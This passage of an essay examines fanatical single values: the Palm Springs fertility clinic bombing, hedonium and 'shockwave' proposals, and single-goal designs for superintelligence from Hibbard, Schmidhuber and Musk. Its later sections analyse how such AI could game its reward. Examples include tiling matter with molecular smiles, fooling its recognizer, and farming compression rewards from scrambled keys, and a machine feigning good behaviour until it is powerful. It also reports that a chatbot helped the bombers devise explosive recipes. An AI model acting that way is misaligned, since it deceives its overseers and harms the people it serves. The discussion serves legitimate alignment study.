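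A grand jury had also indicted Park for malicious destruction of property, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*, but the case never came to trial, so no court has tested the accusations against him. He died on 24 June 2025 in a federal detention center in Los Angeles, and Reuters' *Suspect in California fertility clinic bombing took own life at jail* reports that the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. At the end of the year the FBI was still investigating the attack as terrorism, according to Robles (2025), in *El 2025 estuvo marcado por el crimen en el Valle de Coachella*.

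Investigators also found that Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives three days before Park arrived at his house, according to the Department of Justice. The New York Times reports that both men consulted a chatbot, and that prosecutors said it helped them devise recipes. *Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, does not name the program.

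It is hard to say how much difference the chatbot made, because the public evidence does not show whether it told Bartkus anything he could not have found elsewhere. ABC's Good Morning America found videos linked to him that showed an interest in homemade explosives going back at least six years, so he was not a beginner.

### How much the belief explains

The belief explains why Bartkus chose a fertility clinic, which he would otherwise have had no obvious reason to attack. It explains much less well why he, rather than others who share it, attacked anything. Suppose only 5,000 people in the world are convinced pro-mortalists or antinatalists, which is a guess and probably too low. Even if the charges against Park were true, two violent people in ten years would be one in 2,500.

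Both men appear to have been suicidal. Bartkus had posted on a suicide forum and was in despair over a close friend, who died in April after her partner shot her, allegedly at her request. Park tried to harm himself when the Polish authorities came for him. Most suicidal people never attack anyone, but someone who wants to die does not fear prison or death, which deter most would-be attackers. Their wish to die could also have come first and made a philosophy that praises death attractive. Park, at least, had held the belief since high school, a relative told the FBI, and he was trying to recruit others online in 2016.

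If the prosecutors are right that Park sent the first chemicals in January, the friend's death cannot have started the plan, though it could have affected when Bartkus acted.

There is less evidence that he was isolated in the usual sense. He lived with his family and had at least one close friend and, allegedly, a partner in the plan. Online, he found people who agreed with him. Davis described the two men as equals who had met in internet forums. Campbell reports in *What we know about the man the FBI believes bombed a Palm* that Andy Mills, the Palm Springs police chief, told CNN that people in Bartkus's chat groups must have known he was planning something and should have come forward. This was the chief's opinion, and investigators have not publicly shown what the other members knew. But a small group that already thinks death is good is unlikely to talk one of its members out of an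 attack.

The bombing also conflicted with Bartkus's stated beliefs. He objected to birth because nobody consents to it, but the four people he injured had not consented to being injured. As a way to reduce suffering, the bombing was worse than doing nothing. About 130 million babies are born each year, so even preventing a thousand births would have offset only about four minutes of births worldwide. A careful negative utilitarian would have foreseen this. Bartkus's beliefs probably gave him a target and a justification for something he already had several other reasons to do.

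### From the button to the car bomb

In April 2025, a month before the attack, someone on social media asked Park if he would press a button that would kill a whole tribe and bring the end of all life closer. Park wrote "Yes," according to The New York Times. If he meant it, he gave the same answer as the imaginary ruler Smart described in 1958, an answer Smart considered absurd. The ruler had a weapon that was certain to kill everyone instantly and painlessly, while Bartkus used a car bomb and killed only himself.

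This gap matters more for someone who wants to end all suffering than for most people with a single value, who can get part of what they want from partial success. A forester who plants half the land he wants still gets half the timber. But killing part of humanity leaves survivors injured or grieving, and suffering may well increase unless almost everyone dies. Knutsson doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everyone, and he thinks it would be extremely difficult to do so with pathogens. He considers artificial intelligence one of the most feasible ways to cause human extinction, but warns that it could also lead to far more beings that suffer. Someone without power who thinks this through should therefore prefer persuasion, but someone with enough power would not have this reason to refrain from killing.

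We can't count on everyone to think it through, and Bartkus evidently did not. Davis said his agency's biggest fear was that no law enforcement agency had been tracking either man, yet they could build something so destructive on their own. AI could make two such people more capable. In this case the damage was mostly repairable. The clinic reopened at a temporary site the same month. *Planning Commission approves permit to rebuild fertility clinic damaged in Palm Springs* (Reyes and Lawson, 2026) reports that the city has approved a new building on the old site, with a seven-foot wall and a guardhouse.

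## Proposals to fill the universe with pleasure

Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good would have a reason to turn every planet and star within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A strict negative utilitarian could stop once nobody was left to suffer, but someone maximizing pleasure could always add more. Writers on the long-run future have discussed making hedonium since at least 2012. Most of them do not want it to happen, and nobody has the technology, so we have only arguments to study. These are still useful because the goal can be stated in one sentence and, unlike a target for timber or births, could take up all the matter there is.

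### From hedonium to the utilitronium shockwave

The word "hedonium" comes from the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, in which Shulman (2012) imagined very advanced computers running conscious programs. He called such hardware hedonium if it was designed for pleasure, and dolorium if it was designed to produce as much pain as possible. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal brains produce little pleasure or pain for the energy they burn. If a civilization spread across the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium or dolorium, the pleasure and pain of all humans and animals would be a negligible part of the total.

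A hedonist could then estimate the value of the future as

(amount of hedonium × H) − (amount of dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure from a unit of hedonium and D is the pain from a unit of dolorium. Shulman expected H and D to be equal. In animals, severe pain may be stronger than any pleasure because a deadly injury costs far more offspring than one mating gains, but a designer of artificial minds need not copy this imbalance. If he is right, even a mildly benevolent civilization would do enormous good. Suppose it spends 1 percent of its resources on hedonium, and 0.1 percent goes to dolorium, perhaps because someone wants to blackmail the hedonists. The pleasure is then ten times the pain. If dolorium were ten times as efficient, the two would cancel out.

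One reader objected that pleasure may be intrinsically harder to produce than pain, because a mind can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. Knutsson pointed out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware. Even if finished hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient, dolorium might be easier to build or take fewer resources. The symmetry between them is a guess, since nobody knows how to build either.

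Shulman was answering a narrow question and did not urge anyone to make hedonium. The philosopher David Pearce has written more about the duty to make it. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that classical utilitarianism seems to require a "utilitronium shockwave". A civilization would launch von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. The probes would spread at close to the speed of light, converting our galaxy into blissful matter, then the nearby galaxies, then the surrounding supercluster. A utilitarian cannot dismiss this for being thousands of years away, since pleasure counts equally whenever it occurs.

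"Utilitronium" is a broader term than "hedonium" because it can refer to whatever a theory treats as valuable, such as satisfied preferences, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium*. *Utilitronium*, by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior, says that a paperclip maximizer's utilitronium is paperclips, but that no uniform kind of matter would be best for anyone with more complex values.

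Pearce uses the shockwave to argue that classical utilitarians are more dangerous than negative utilitarians, reversing the usual view. On his account, a negative utilitarian has no duties left once intelligent beings have eliminated the biology of suffering. A classical utilitarian "seems ethically committed" to a large-scale version of the replacement problem, in which all accessible matter, including humans and other animals, is converted into matter optimized for pleasure.

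Pearce himself favors what he calls gradients of bliss. People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, but their worst moments would be better than our best. He argues that uniform pleasure would not work because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. He writes that utilitronium "cannot motivate" anyone except a rare "hyper-systematiser" who finds its simplicity elegant. In 2025, his website, HedWeb, still described gradients of bliss as the future of life.

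Nick Bostrom brought hedonium to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered what would happen if a machine did whatever was morally best and hedonism were correct. He suggested keeping a small reserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and their descendants could flourish for billions of years, and letting the machine convert everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies, into hedonium. He was asking how much we should be willing to sacrifice if hedonism were true, without arguing that it is.

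### A hedonium shockwave as a charitable cause

One clear proposal is *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. The writer calls the shockwave the best thing intelligent life could ever bring about, asks how people could make it more likely, and insists that the post is not a joke at utilitarianism's expense.

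The argument depends on scale. Suppose a hedonium universe would contain 10¹⁸ times as much happiness as everyone alive today will ever have. An action that raised its probability by one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹², would then produce an expected gain of

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁶,

or a million times the happiness of everyone now alive. No hospital or vaccine could compete with that. The writer denies that this is a Pascal's mugging, in which someone uses a tiny chance of an enormous reward to justify almost any demand.

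But the calculation works only if we know which actions make the shockwave more likely. A public campaign for it could persuade a few people and frighten many more into banning the necessary research. If the campaign lowered the probability by one in a trillion, then by the same arithmetic it would be a million times worse than losing all the happiness of everyone alive. The vast stakes increase both the benefit if the campaign helps and the harm if it backfires, but they don't help us tell which it would do.

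People who replied to the post suggested more ordinary work. One advised anyone with this goal to help humanity survive and get better at space travel, since research on hedonium would be centuries too early. Another recommended a "long reflection", the philosopher William MacAskill's idea that humanity should first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to do with the universe. If the shockwave turned out to be right, people could start it then. For now, a supporter of hedonium following this advice would behave much like anyone else who worries about human extinction, as passengers on Alexander's train lines travel together through the middle of the city.

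As a concession, the post also suggests that the probes could leave alone every solar system that contains life, which would still give them 99.999...999 percent of the universe. The writer hopes this would calm people who fear the shockwave, and calls it a "hedge" in case existence has some meaning beyond happiness. Art and culture could continue in the spared systems. A person who hedges against being wrong lacks the certainty of an ideological fanatic, but this hedge is extremely small, since everything outside it would still depend on hedonism being right.

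### The case that everything else is waste

Pummer (2017) defines hedonism as the view that only pleasure is good for individuals in itself, and only pain is bad for them in itself. Pluralists think other things, such as friendship or knowledge, are also good in themselves. For a hedonist, a friendship is worth exactly the pleasure it causes. If a galaxy's energy could support either a civilization or a trillion times as much pleasure as that civilization would contain, a hedonist would think that choosing the civilization meant giving up nearly all the good the energy could do.

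Most of us find a universe of hedonium repellent, but hedonists can argue that this reaction is poor evidence against it. Shulman notes that we have never experienced the intense pleasures hedonium would produce, so we may underestimate them. Pearce suspects that we dislike the prospect because we expect to lose ourselves in it. He replies that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that it makes them lose their sense of identity. A hedonist can add that the sense of meaning is also a feeling, so engineers could build it into hedonium. If we imagine hedonium as a drugged stupor, we are imagining something less pleasant than what is proposed.

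These replies address the complaint that hedonium would be unpleasant or feel empty, but not the objection of someone who wants her discoveries and friendships to be real. It is possible to feel that one has a friend without having one, as the second of Yudkowsky's three minds did.

### Boredom, reality and happy lives

The first of those minds, which lacks boredom and replays its best experience forever, is almost hedonium. Hedonists answer that nobody in such a universe would be bored. In a reply to critics of his own theory, MacAskill imagines a choice between an extremely long life full of different wonderful experiences and the single best moment repeated again and again. He expects many people to choose the varied life even if the repetition would never bore them.

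Suppose instead that every morning you must choose between the best possible day and the second best, without remembering your earlier choices. You would have good reason to choose the best day every time, and would end up with the repetition you had just rejected. The answers differ because you first judged a whole life from the outside and then judged a single day from within. Yudkowsky trusts the first judgment, while the hedonist trusts the second because she thinks only what someone feels at some moment can be good.

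Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether we care about anything besides how life feels. The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank and believe it is all real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not only to feel as if we had done them. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and nearly half preferred to stay. So some of our reluctance to plug in probably comes from attachment to the life we know. But many people in his study wanted to leave, which is hard to explain if pleasure is all anyone wants.

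A further objection applies even to people who have always called themselves utilitarians. At present, only animals and people can feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to help them live well. When utilitarians imagine a good future, they usually picture people, perhaps simulated ones, who learn things and fall in love. But advanced technology could produce pleasure without such lives. The most efficient way might be to simulate the second in which someone hears "yes" to a marriage proposal and run it in a loop, without the courtship or the marriage.

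Relationships could be among the first things a pleasure maximizer eliminates. If a thousand simulated people all know one another, each needs some representation of the other 999, which makes 999,000 representations that a thousand hermits would not need. The maximizer would create the hermits unless friendship increased pleasure enough to justify the extra computing. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, because pleasure and happy lives go together in ordinary conditions but not under extreme optimization.

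A hedonist could answer that pleasure may require something like a human life, perhaps because consciousness does. That would be lucky, but people who want happy lives would still have reason to reject hedonism. If they would reject hedonium if pleasure could exist without lives, they already value something besides pleasure. A hedonist who accepts a single second of pleasure looped over and over is at least consistent, and this objection gives her no reason to change her mind.

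She should worry more about making a mistake by her own standards. No experiment can yet show whether a given machine feels anything. Suppose she has two designs for hedonium, A and B, only one of which works, and she thinks A is 60 percent likely to be the one that works. Using only A gives an expected 60 percent of the possible pleasure, while dividing the universe equally between A and B guarantees 50 percent. If twice as much pleasure is always twice as good, she should use only A and accept a 40 percent chance of filling the universe with machines that feel nothing. Every hedonist would agree that such a universe is worthless, which makes it a near miss of the first kind. She could reduce the danger by waiting until she knew more.

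### Perfect bliss or mild contentment?

A hedonist who wants to maximize pleasure may prefer mediocre experiences to perfect bliss. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers robots that copy themselves, spread through space and produce pleasant experiences. He assumes that each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last. The robots would then produce more total welfare with a mix of mediocre experiences than by perfecting the experiences on every planet they reached. The title seems to allude to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of people with barely good lives who eat potatoes and listen to Muzak.

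A much simpler model than Trammell's shows why the resources needed for each experience matter. Suppose that an experience of intensity q takes F + q² units of resources. F is a fixed amount, such as the hardware needed to feel anything at all, and q² is the amount needed to make the experience more intense. With 1,000 units, the maximizer can create 1,000 / (F + q²) experiences, and the total pleasure is that number times q.

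| Intensity of each experience, q | Total pleasure if F = 1 | Total pleasure if F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 |
| 3 | 300 | 28 |
| 10 | 99 | 50 |

The best intensity is the square root of F. If consciousness requires few resources, with F = 1, the ideal universe has 500 very mild experiences. If it requires many, with F = 100, the ideal universe has five experiences, each ten times as intense. If it had no fixed resource requirement, the best intensity would be as close to zero as possible. The maximizer values the same thing in every case, so whether it creates ecstasy or something like faint contentment depends only on the resources consciousness requires.

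In Trammell's model, if the robots have only a limited time to work, spreading further brings diminishing returns, so they generally improve what they have already settled. One reason may be geometric. A sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed has eight times as much volume after two years as after one, but only about 3 percent more after 101 years than after 100. Late in the process, then, a robot can do more by improving its own planet than by looking for another.

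Someone who became a hedonist because she wanted a universe of ecstasy might therefore discover that her principle required a universe of mild contentment. She could accept this, or she could admit that she had also cared about intensity and that "maximize pleasure" had left out part of what she wanted. Estimating the resources needed to produce each kind of pleasure would have revealed the omission.

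### The Saturation View

Copies are cheap, so a maximizer of total pleasure will usually find the most efficient kind of experience and repeat it. MacAskill (2026), in *The Saturation View*, calls this the monoculture problem. In this draft, which Forethought published and which comes out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live excellent lives that are all different. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are exact copies of the happiest person in Variety. Most theories of how to compare populations rank Homogeneity higher, and MacAskill shows that this follows from two plausible rules:

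1. If we make some people in a world better off and nobody worse off, the world improves. So raising everyone in Variety to the level of the happiest person would be an improvement.
2. Two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. So the improved version of Variety is exactly as good as Homogeneity.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

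MacAskill rejects both rules in their general form but keeps versions that apply only when the two worlds being compared are equally varied. He instead pictures all possible kinds of experience as a color wheel lit by tiny lights. Each good experience brightens its own place on the wheel and the places nearby, but the brighter a place already is, the less the next experience adds, up to a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total light on the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

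He illustrates this with a wheel of nine cells in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for kinds of intense experience, and the middle one for experiences that barely matter. He divides the welfare of an experience in an outer cell equally among that cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A cell with total welfare x has brightness x / (x + 1). The table applies these rules to two kinds of world. One has a single kind of experience, in the middle of a side, and the other divides the same total welfare equally among all eight outer kinds.

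| Total welfare | Value with one kind of experience | Value with all eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 72 | 5.54 | 7.90 |
| 720 | 5.95 | 8.87 |
| No limit | approaches 6 | approaches 9 |

A varied world with 72 units of welfare is better than a uniform one with 720. A hedonist would say that the uniform world is ten times as good because it contains ten times as much pleasure. In the full theory, each kind of experience can contribute only a tiny part of the possible value, so a universe of identical hedonium would achieve almost none of it. But when few experiences are near-copies of each other, the theory behaves much like ordinary utilitarianism, and saving ten people with a vaccine is worth about ten times as much as saving one.

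The limit on brightness also weakens the argument from scale. If the best possible world has a value of 1, raising its probability by one in a trillion can never be worth more than a trillionth. If we already have a guaranteed future worth 0.5, any gamble with less than a 50 percent chance of success is worse, assuming that failure leaves us with nothing.

Diminishing returns do not require a limit on how bright a cell can get. The logarithm of x grows ever more slowly but has no maximum. If a cell's brightness were the base-10 logarithm of 1 + x, where x is the units of welfare in it, enough barely pleasant experiences in one cell could outweigh any varied paradise. Reaching a brightness of 20 would take about 10²⁰ units of welfare, but a universe without limits could supply them. This is like what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a much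 larger one with lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill answers that there is only so much of the wheel to light up. He also admits that he chose parts of the structure because they give attractive results, so someone who doesn't already find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant has less reason to accept them.

The limit also creates a problem with suffering. If suffering has diminishing effects too, then doubling the amount of one kind hardly makes a world worse when it already contains a huge amount. With the formula x / (x + 1), going from 99 units of suffering in a cell to 199 lowers the value of the world by only 0.005. A new pleasure of just 0.01 units in an empty cell adds 0.0099, so adding the 100 units of suffering together with this trivial novelty would improve the world. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties of this kind the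 strongest argument against his view. He could let suffering add up without limit, but then preventing a tiny chance of an enormous amount of it would outweigh everything else.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety would make some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill responds that the same is true of any theory that values art or nature for its own sake. He also compares people to moments in one life. A varied life may be better than one that repeats its best moment, even though most of its moments are less good. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the person who has the less good moments also has the rest of the varied life, whereas each person in Variety has only their own life.

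If the Saturation View is right, value is even more fragile than it first appears. MacAskill notes that a future full of joyful and very different human lives might achieve only a small part of the possible value, because it would leave out the good experiences of minds unlike ours. A person who adopted the view as her one explicit value would then have a reason to replace many of those humans with stranger creatures. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that the theory still treats experience as something to map, measure and score, when people find out what is worth caring about by living their own lives. This objection is a fair warning to anyone who wants to maximize value as the view measures it. MacAskill himself treats the view as a draft and does not claim that we should simply believe it.

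### What it would cost to spare the Milky Way

Bostrom's reserve would be very cheap for a hedonist. Toby Ord estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a civilization leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies. This is fewer than Bostrom's hundred billion, because the universe is expanding and has already carried many of the galaxies we can see out of reach. If all galaxies are equally useful, giving up the Milky Way costs

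1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.000000005 percent

of the possible pleasure. An equal share of an 80-year life would be about an eighth of a second. The Milky Way is bigger than most galaxies, but even if it were ten times as useful as the average one, the loss would come to little more than a second. If slower probes could reach only one in a hundred of those galaxies, the loss would still be one part in 200 million.

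A hedonist who spared the Milky Way would lose about as much as if she started a hundred days late. Ord estimates that the most distant galaxies we could reach are now about 16.5 billion light-years away, and that this limit shrinks by roughly one light-year per year. The reachable volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast, so each year we lose about 3 / 16.5 billion of the reachable galaxies, or between three and four galaxies. If refusing to spare the Milky Way would lead to a year-long dispute with everyone who lives there, she would lose more from the dispute than from sparing it.

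By the same arithmetic, a long reflection of 10,000 years before acting would put about 36,000 galaxies out of reach, or 0.0002 percent of the total, not counting the starlight wasted in the meantime. Someone who thought there was even a 1 percent chance that the reflection would reveal a serious mistake, such as a design for hedonium that would feel nothing, should readily accept this loss.

The hedonist can also offer more than the proposal in the forum post, which was to spare only solar systems with life. If Earth is the only inhabited planet, that proposal leaves humanity with a single star, which will eventually die. Sparing the whole Milky Way would leave everyone else at least 100 billion stars, and the hedonist would still give up almost none of the universe. Pearce proposes a similar compromise, with a shockwave that spreads only outside the home of living beings. He expects most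 opponents not to care what happens to lifeless matter, just as people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon.

One reader of *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* objected to handing over 99.9999 percent of the universe to people who only want hedonium. The reader wanted to turn a great deal of matter into art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and saw the distant galaxies as the place where almost everything worth having could still happen. The reader did not object to hedonists filling their own part of the universe with pleasure, and was open to moral trade.

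Whether the Milky Way is a good offer therefore depends on how quickly other people's values reach diminishing returns. The next table compares three groups. For the first, twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. The other two value g galaxies at g / (g + k), where k is the number of galaxies that would give them half of the maximum possible value. The percentages show how much value each group gets compared with having all 20 billion galaxies.

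| What the group wants | With the Milky Way alone | With half of all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| As many varied minds as possible, without limit | 0.000000005% | 50% |
| A long and good future for humanity (k = 0.01) | 99% | almost 100% |
| A vast range of cultures and minds (k = 1 billion) | 0.0000001% | 95% |

The hedonist and people in the second group lose almost nothing under Bostrom's compromise. The second group probably includes most of us, since few people have plans for galaxies billions of light-years away. People in the other two groups lose nearly everything. Someone who accepts the Saturation View could easily belong to the third group, because one galaxy might not have room for enough different kinds of minds.

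These groups could ask for an equal division instead. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman considered a contest between "Eudaimonians", who want to use the universe for welfare, and "Locusts", who only want to spread. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast by sending out probes at nearly full speed and producing welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies. If the two sides divided the accessible universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good for the Eudaimonians as having all of it. Giving up half the universe would be a much larger loss to a hedonist than giving up a single galaxy, so she would accept such a division only if she could not expect to do better by refusing.

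It is also not obvious that a hedonist should get half of the galaxies. Dividing them equally among the roughly eight billion people alive today would give each person two or three. If one person in a thousand wanted hedonium, the hedonists would receive about 20 million galaxies, and everyone else would have 19.98 billion instead of a single galaxy.

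## Proposals to give a superintelligent machine a single goal

Several people who build or fund artificial intelligence have proposed a single goal for a machine far more capable than any human. Bill Hibbard wanted machines to make people happy, and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave machines a drive to discover patterns. Elon Musk argued that a curious machine would spare humanity, and the founders of effective accelerationism want intelligence to grow as fast as it can. These goals all sound kinder and more appealing than maximizing paperclips.

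### Why one principle seems to be enough

By 2007, Yudkowsky had met many people who thought they knew the one simple goal that would make a superintelligence safe. His essay *Fake Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who wants the machine to maximize complexity. (A utility function scores every possible outcome, so that a maximizer can choose the one with the highest score.) If you ask this person what will happen to the love between mothers and children, they answer that such relationships are very complex, so the machine will encourage them.

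Yudkowsky points out that the person stopped searching as soon as the principle gave a welcome result. A machine that maximized complexity would keep looking for anything more complex than a mother and child. By one standard definition, something's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, so random noise is more complex than any family.

A person who proposes complexity as the machine's only goal has relied on all their other values without noticing. They pictured things they already loved and saw that those things were complex. The machine would search the same possibilities without those other values, so it would have no reason to choose the same ones.

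The reason someone gives for recommending complexity shows what they value. Someone who recommends it because it will protect a mother's love values the love. If they cared only about complexity, they would value the love only for being complex, and would stop valuing it if it became simpler. Yudkowsky compares putting human morality into a simple utility function to compressing a large computer file to ten bits, which can distinguish only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different files.

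One reader of the essay defended trying to state your values in as few principles as possible. The attempt shows you where the principles fail, and sometimes you decide that a principle was right and your old opinion was wrong, as people have about the treatment of animals. But they changed their minds by comparing the principle with everything else they believed, which a machine that had only the principle could not do.

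### Hibbard's machine that loves everyone

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that laws could not control a superintelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and the machine could look for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving it "unconditional love for all humans" instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into a more complex machine as its basic values, so that human happiness rewarded it and unhappiness punished it. The more complex machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and could value health and wealth.

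Hibbard warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, for an average of 6. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 8.5. He wanted the machine to behave like a mother, who values each of her children and gives her attention to the one who needs it.

In a 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a recognizable smile took a million atoms, the atoms in one body could make 7 × 10²¹ smiles, far more than everyone who has ever lived could produce by smiling.

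Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, and that this recognizer "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular faces. He asked Yudkowsky not to assume a poor version of his idea.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that examples cannot fully teach a machine what its makers mean. He told a story, which he admitted might not be true, about a program that researchers trained to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It passed every test on the researchers' own photographs but failed the Army's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognize the weather.

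The problem appears even in black-and-white pictures of four pixels, of which there are 16. If a teacher tells the machine which of ten pictures are smiles, there are still 2⁶, or 64, ways to classify the other six, and all of them fit what the teacher said. Real photographs leave far more possibilities open. A person seeing a molecular smile for the first time knows that it does not count because they know what the smile was for, and that purpose was not in the training pictures.

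In Hibbard's 2001 design, the reward depends on what the built-in recognizer accepts. A superintelligence could tell a molecule from a person, as Hibbard rightly said, but it would still receive the reward if the recognizer accepted the molecule as a person. His best answer is that engineers would test the recognizer on such cases beforehand, but this would work only for the cases they thought of.

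Yudkowsky also objected that even if the recognizer made no mistakes and accepted only real human faces, the machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile and copy them. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so they would see nothing wrong. A reader of the essay added that the programmers' own smiles would hardly matter to the machine, and that it would behave well mainly to deceive them until it could make far more smiles.

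Hibbard had revised the plan by the time of this exchange. In his 2004 version, the machine keeps learning what humans and happiness are, and the people it currently recognizes as human confirm or reject its judgments. This removes the fixed recognizer but makes the definition of "human" circular, because the machine's idea of who is human determines who can correct it. Yudkowsky imagined the machine producing vast numbers of things that counted as people and approved of whatever was easiest to make. If a majority decided, a little over eight billion of them could outvote all living humans.

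In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. By then he had restated the goal as "long-term life satisfaction", and he realized that a machine could maximize it by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. If satisfaction is the share of a person's wishes that come true, someone who gets five of ten wishes is 50 percent satisfied. The machine could raise that to 100 percent by granting the other five wishes or by removing them from the person's mind. After this admission, Hibbard considered the argument about smiling faces moot.

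The error he admitted is more serious than the one he denied, because the people in this future are real and their satisfaction is genuine. In his later designs, the machine judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. A machine that judges the future by what people want today gains nothing by changing what they will want later, but it may hold our descendants to our opinions.

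### Schmidhuber's reward for discovery

Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and looks for patterns that let it store the same data in fewer bits. Its reward for curiosity is the number of bits it saves:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning.

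The agent gets a large reward for discovering Newton's law of gravity, because one short formula replaces a separate description of every falling apple. It gets no reward for observing a dark room, which it can already describe in a few bits, or white noise, which has no pattern that could shorten its description. A new song is rewarding while the listener is learning its structure and becomes boring after ten hearings. Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains much of science, art and humor. When he taught himself to juggle, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

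He had already closed one loophole himself. In 1990 he rewarded his program for making wrong predictions, assuming it would learn from them. Such an agent could watch white noise forever and be rewarded for being wrong every time. In 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

Yudkowsky found another loophole when Schmidhuber presented the theory at a conference in 2009. According to *unforeseen maximum*, an explanatory article on AI safety, Schmidhuber called compression progress the best and most moral goal for an AI and expected it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that a machine could do better by building devices that work as follows:

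1. The device scrambles a million zeros with a random key of 256 bits, which it keeps secret from the machine.
2. The machine sees a million digits that look like noise and needs about a million bits to store them.
3. The device reveals the key.
4. The machine can now store the same digits as "a million zeros, scrambled with this key", which takes perhaps 300 bits.
5. The device chooses a new key and starts again.

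The song in the next table is a made-up example, but the other figures follow from the rules above.

| What the machine observes | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | about 10 | about 10 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A new song | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Scrambled zeros, then the key | 1,000,000 | 300 | 999,700 |

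The machine would never exhaust this reward. Even after learning over a billion rounds that the scrambling hid only zeros, it could not compress the next million digits without the next key. A world that maximized compression progress would therefore contain as many of these devices as possible and nobody doing science.

Schmidhuber's paper assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. The devices break this assumption, because knowing an old key doesn't help predict the next one. Even if the machine were rewarded only for finding patterns that improve later predictions, a device could run through an endless series of invented laws of nature, each lasting long enough for the machine to be rewarded for learning it. *unforeseen maximum* warns that blocking one bad option often makes a similar one the best that remains.

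Schmidhuber's best defense is that the paper also makes a more modest claim than the one attributed to the talk. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that someone else has given them. Curiosity helps when rewards for solving those problems are rare, much as a child who plays with everything will know more when a real task comes along. He says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". A robot that used curiosity this way might spend some time on scrambled zeros and then return to its work, but the reward for the work would have to be very large to compete with the 999,700 bits it earns from each puzzle.

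The theory may not even fully describe human curiosity. Looks (2010) notes in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to humans, and that people like their rewards arranged so that they don't tire of them too soon. The New Atlantis (2009), in its live blog of the talk, gave the example of a Jackson Pollock painting. Simple equations may lie behind the drips, but people go to a museum to see the painting.

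### Musk's curious machine

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", which he called the best thing he could come up with for safety. Such a machine would try to understand the universe, and he expected it to be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He said Earth, for example, is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality explicitly, as other companies do with written rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine trained to be good could easily become the opposite.

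Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) and writes that he feels deep affection for the plan but thinks it would be disastrous. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. He adds that researchers have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

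Musk compared a world with people to one without them. A maximizer would also compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Alexander suggests that it might scan everyone, run simulations that use few resources, and replace us with intelligent lizards once it had learned what it could from us.

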